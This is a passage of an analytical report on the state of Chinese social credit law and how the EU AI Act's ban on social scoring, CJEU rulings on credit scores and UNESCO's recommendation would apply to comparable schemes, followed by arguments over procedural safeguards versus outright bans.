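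The draft had not become law as of January 2026, according to *Social Credit System Development Law*, NPC Observer's page tracking the bill. A legislative spokesperson did not name it in April among the year's priority bills. It was also missing from the bills announced on 30 October for the next session, as Wei reported in People's Daily.

Creemers (2020), a Leiden University specialist in Chinese technology policy, expected a social credit law to stop local overreach, limit blacklists to serious offences and make it easier to get off them. Six years later there is still no such law, but the central authorities have moved towards all three goals through guidelines, catalogues and rules on credit repair. Backer (2025), an American law professor, described the March 2025 guidelines as the first major conceptual statement on social credit in over a decade.

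### The review of Shanghai's rule on criminal records

Chinese citizens can ask the national legislature to review a local rule they think conflicts with the constitution or a national law. One such request concerned people from elsewhere in China who live in Shanghai and want a permanent *hukou*, the household registration that gives access to many local public services. Shanghai had long refused applicants with a criminal record.

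The legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission rejected this condition. Changhao's *2025 Recording & Review Report* lists the commission's three reasons: the condition was inconsistent with equality before the law, no national law provided for it, and it conflicted with a Party decision to seal the records of minor offences. The commission said restrictions on people already punished must be "genuinely necessary and confined to a specific scope". Shanghai repealed the condition in November 2025.

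Like joint punishment, the condition turned a court's finding in one case into a lasting disadvantage in another area of life, though it was not part of the social credit system. In 2024 the commission had also objected to local rules that denied some welfare benefits to people with criminal records or permanently barred them from certain professions. The same reasoning could help people who still face consequences from blacklisting long after they have put things right.

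The commission can review court rules too. In another case from 2025, it got a provincial high court to withdraw a rule that let judges restart the deadline for deciding a case. Someone could therefore ask it to review the Supreme People's Court's order against high spending, which also applies to debtors who have no money. There is no sign that such a request has succeeded.

Citizens and organisations submitted a record 6,705 requests in 2025, and the commission described 11 cases in which a rule failed its review. The commission chose which cases to describe, so they cannot be used to calculate a success rate. The process examines rules and does not compensate individuals, so it is a poor remedy for someone currently barred from boarding a train.

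### What the EU prohibits

The European Union has banned some social scoring since 2 February 2025, under Article 5(1)(c) of its AI Act. The ban applies only if all of the following are true:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or on known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics.
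3. The resulting score leads to worse treatment of a person or group.
4. This treatment either occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

*Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets these conditions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

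The Act defines an AI system, roughly, as software that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce a prediction, recommendation or decision. Software that only applies rules written entirely by people does not count.

The Commission reads the second condition broadly. Social behaviour includes volunteering, obeying traffic rules and paying debts, and personal characteristics include income, health, address and family situation. The score can be a number, a rank or a label. A single rating based on one situation would usually not count, because the data must cover a period of time.

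Singling a person out for extra inspections meets the third condition, even if the person suffers no actual harm. The score must play a sufficiently important part, but it need not be the only cause. An agency therefore can't avoid the ban just by having an official sign each decision. Rewards can count as well, since favouring some people can put others at a disadvantage.

The Commission illustrates the fourth condition with an insurer that sets life insurance premiums using a bank's spending data, which was collected in an unrelated context. Its example of disproportionate treatment is a municipality that withdraws benefits from residents whom an AI system rates as less trustworthy, partly because they volunteered too little or returned library books late.

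Lawful evaluation for a specific purpose is still allowed. A lender can score customers on their income and debts, and the police can combine data from several contexts to investigate crime, if the data are relevant and the consequences proportionate. This exception gives national lawmakers considerable influence, because a government could try to make a doubtful source of data "relevant" by naming it in a statute. The statute would still have to comply with EU law.

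The Commission's original proposal covered only public authorities, according to Kuo, and lawmakers extended it to private companies. *Scoring EU citizen in the AI era*, an academic analysis, notes that lawmakers debated social scoring much less than facial recognition and other biometric identification. This may help explain why they left so many details to the guidelines.

### Three schemes under the EU test

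The AI Act does not apply to Chinese authorities using their own systems in China, but applying the conditions of its ban to similar schemes shows what the ban covers.

| | City points scheme | Court list of debtors | Welfare risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | No for a fixed table, probably for a trained model | No, a judge decides | Usually |
| Evaluation over time | Yes | Doubtful, since it may rest on one unpaid judgment | Yes |
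| Worse treatment | Yes, if a low score costs people something | Yes | Yes, extra checks count |
| Unrelated or disproportionate | Often | Arguably | Depends on the data |
| Likely result | Legal or banned, depending on the technology | Not banned | Depends on the model |

The Commission's example of the untrustworthy library users closely resembles one of the harsher Chinese points schemes. But in Rongcheng, a villager added up the points on a calculator. A European city that calculated scores this way would not break Article 5, however unfair its points table was, though it would probably break data protection law. If the city trained a model to produce the same scores, the Article 5 ban could apply.

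Schemes that only give rewards are harder to judge. The Commission accepts that an online shop may offer faster refunds to good customers because everyone else keeps the normal service. By that reasoning, Fuzhou's subway discount would be acceptable, but its express queue would be harder to defend if it made the ordinary queue much slower.

The European ban on social scoring does not cover a court's list of debtors, because a judge makes the finding and software only passes it on. Yet a debtor on the list may lose access to flights, hotels and private schooling for a child over an unpaid loan. The ban would therefore not apply to the penalties for which Chinese social credit is best known. Any challenge to them would have to rely on other European rules, such as the right to private life.

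The ban does not cover most company scores either, because it protects people. It does apply if a company's score combines evaluations of individuals, such as all its employees, and directly affects them.

Whether a welfare scoring system is legal depends on its inputs. One of the Commission's examples of a banned system is a model that looks for benefit fraud using a spouse's nationality, behaviour on social media or performance at work. Rotterdam's model, which used data on claimants' appearance and language, would probably be illegal today. The French family benefits model relies mainly on income, past benefits and household circumstances, which are clearly connected to overpayments. It is also unclear whether the French model counts as an AI system, because its statistical method is fairly simple.

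Accuracy is not a condition of the AI Act's ban, so a nearly useless score might be legal if its data are relevant and its consequences mild. An accurate score can still be illegal if it uses unrelated data. The Act's separate rules for high-risk AI do address quality, for example by requiring good data and human oversight, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Until then, a welfare score that is not banned faces few duties under the Act.

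### Enforcement so far

No authority is known to have punished anyone for social scoring under the AI Act, partly because enforcement began late. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the enforcement rules for the prohibitions took effect. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2025. The dates probably differ because the rules on fines came into force before those on supervision.

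National authorities do most of the work of enforcing the EU's AI Act, and many countries were slow to set them up. Member states were due to name their national contact points by August 2025. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list had entries for only eight of the 27.

Denmark has moved faster, completing its first inspections for banned AI practices in September 2026, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). The inspections covered telemarketing among other industries. The agency also supervises the ban on social scoring in Denmark. In Italy, the data protection authority cited the AI Act in May 2026 when it warned a start-up about software that inferred employees' stress from their chat messages. PPC Land's *Italy warns AI startup Slack stress-detection plug-in may violate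 two EU laws* describes this as one of the first such actions in Europe. The warning did not involve social scoring or a fine.

The maximum fine for a company is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined. A city that uses an illegal score may therefore avoid a fine that a company selling one could face, although a supervisor can still order the city to stop.

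Most member states told the Commission they saw no need to change the list of banned practices, mainly because nobody had experience of applying it. Authorities would learn much more from a first ruling on a welfare model than from the guidelines, especially about which data count as unrelated.

### European rulings on credit scores

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled on scores under the General Data Protection Regulation. Article 22 of the regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them.

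The first case began when a German bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

Without this ruling, the bank could have said that it didn't know how the score worked, and SCHUFA that it hadn't refused anybody a loan. The ruling may also matter for welfare scores, since an agency can't rely on the inspector's formal role if the inspector nearly always follows the ranking. The agency could still argue that a request for payslips doesn't affect a claimant significantly enough for the ruling to apply.

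In the second case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025 the court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the company could explain how different data would have changed the result.

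Companies often refuse such explanations because their formulas are trade secrets. The court ruled that a company that refuses on these grounds must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the customer's right to know. This allows more disclosure than residents could get for the four Chinese city scores whose weights the authorities kept secret.

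### UNESCO's recommendation

In November 2021 China and the other 192 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' educational and scientific organisation, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. It states that governments and companies should not use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance.

The recommendation is not binding and does not define social scoring. China could accept it and keep its blacklists, because they do not depend on AI. The recommendation is more useful as a standard for critics to cite than as a limit on governments.

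### The case for better procedure

Reformers accept that authorities will keep records on people and want to make those records fair. Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale set out an influential version of this position in *The Scored Society* (2014), an article about private scoring in the United States. They argued that people need a form of due process for scores, the chance to see and challenge the basis of a decision that harms them. They also argued that regulators should be able to test scoring systems for bias and arbitrary results, and that people should be able to see how a change such as paying off a debt would alter their score.

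Under this approach, a Chinese social credit statute would define its terms clearly, permit only a short list of data, and require notice before a listing, reasons for it, review by a person and an appeal to someone outside the agency. Trauth-Goik and Sel do not propose all of these measures, but their criticism of the draft law also suggests a need for clear definitions and attention to side effects.

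The best argument for procedural safeguards is that they could have caught many of the known errors, which were simple. If the court had confirmed that its order was delivered, for example, it would have had no reason to list the furniture maker in Hai'an. Giving notice and reasons is also a small burden compared with the damage from a wrongful travel ban. Abolishing records could leave officials relying on rumours and personal connections, which are even harder to challenge.

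Governments reply that openness helps people cheat, as the Dutch state argued in the SyRI case. Citron and Pasquale answer that regulators can inspect a model in confidence even if the public cannot. The Court of Justice chose a similar solution for trade secrets in the Austrian case.

More seriously, a fair procedure can enforce an unfair rule. Officials in Inner Mongolia could have given a parent notice, reasons and a careful hearing, and still blacklisted them for keeping a child at home in protest. Human review can also become a formality if inspectors have too many files, which is a risk in France's checks on jobseekers.

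### The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban object to some scores even when the records are correct and the appeals are fair. The EU's data protection authorities took this view in their 2021 comments on the proposed AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, they warned that social scoring "is against the EU fundamental values" and wanted a broader ban than the one proposed.

Their case is clearest when the score is accurate. Suppose people who return library books late are slightly more likely to miss a rent payment. A city could predict missed rent a little better by using this, and give those people lower priority for public housing. But people borrow books on the understanding that a late return leads to a small fine. If it can also keep them from getting a home, any minor lapse could harm them in unrelated parts of their lives. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued more generally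 in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that people's standing in one area of life should not determine what they get in another.

Scores can also change why people behave well. In *On Social Machines for Algorithmic Regulation*, Cristianini and Scantamburlo (2019) examine systems that monitor people and automatically give them personal rewards and penalties. They warn that such systems can interfere with people's autonomy, and that a system built to maximise some measure may not serve the public. Meritown's partly fictional volunteering records illustrate the second danger.

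Tim O'Reilly, the technology publisher whose proposal they discuss, sees more promise in this kind of regulation. Ride-hailing apps drop drivers with bad ratings, and O'Reilly argued in 2013 that this can protect passengers better than official rules and inspections. But passengers rate drivers on their driving and service, so the example supports scores confined to one area, which most supporters of a ban would allow.

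A harder objection is that democracies also impose penalties unrelated to the offence. The United States refuses passports to parents who owe more than 2,500 dollars in child support. EU countries exclude companies with unpaid taxes from public contracts. Both rules pressure debtors who might otherwise never pay, much as the Chinese travel ban does. If every penalty had to relate to the offence, courts would lose a way to reach debtors who hide their money.

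Supporters of a ban can answer that these are single rules with known consequences. A parent who owes child support can find out what will happen and how to prevent it. A general score, by contrast, adds up many small things, and nobody can tell which of them led to someone being refused a flat. This is a strong argument against broad scores for residents, but it does not settle the case against joint punishment, in which one finding leads to penalties in many areas. Kuo sees disproportion in the official slogan for joint punishment, that someone who is dishonest in one area will face restrictions everywhere.

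### Whether procedure can bind the Chinese state

Other critics doubt that legal safeguards can do much to restrain a government that controls the courts. Yu-Jie Chen, Ching-Fu Lin and Han-Wei Liu argued in *"Rule of Trust"* (2018) that China was using vague rules about trustworthiness to shape behaviour without the limits that law normally places on power.

Good evidence supports this doubt. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, told Chinese judges to resist the Western idea of judicial independence. The officials in Zhengzhou who turned depositors' health codes red ignored the rules on what the codes were for. Trauth-Goik and Sel add that vagueness has helped the authorities by letting them apply social credit to each new problem. A precise law would reduce that freedom, which may be one reason it has not passed.

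The counterargument is that courts and legislatures that lack independence can still restrain lower officials when the central leadership wants them to. Shanghai dropped its rule on criminal records, and cities largely stopped punishing people for low scores after the central government told them to. Most disputes over records are also not political. If a court has listed the wrong builder, no one in the leadership has a reason to defend the mistake, and a deadline for correcting it is useful.

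This reply is much weaker when the central leadership supports the policy behind a penalty, as it did in Inner Mongolia. Creemers warned of a related danger in 2020. A more centralised system might treat people more consistently, but combined with expanded surveillance it would also give the state more capacity for intrusive control. Making the blacklist more accurate for ordinary debtors can also make it more effective against dissidents.

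Independent courts do not guarantee accountability, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed. But a Dutch court did rule against SyRI, which had a basis in national law. The same challenge could not succeed in China, where courts cannot strike down a national law.
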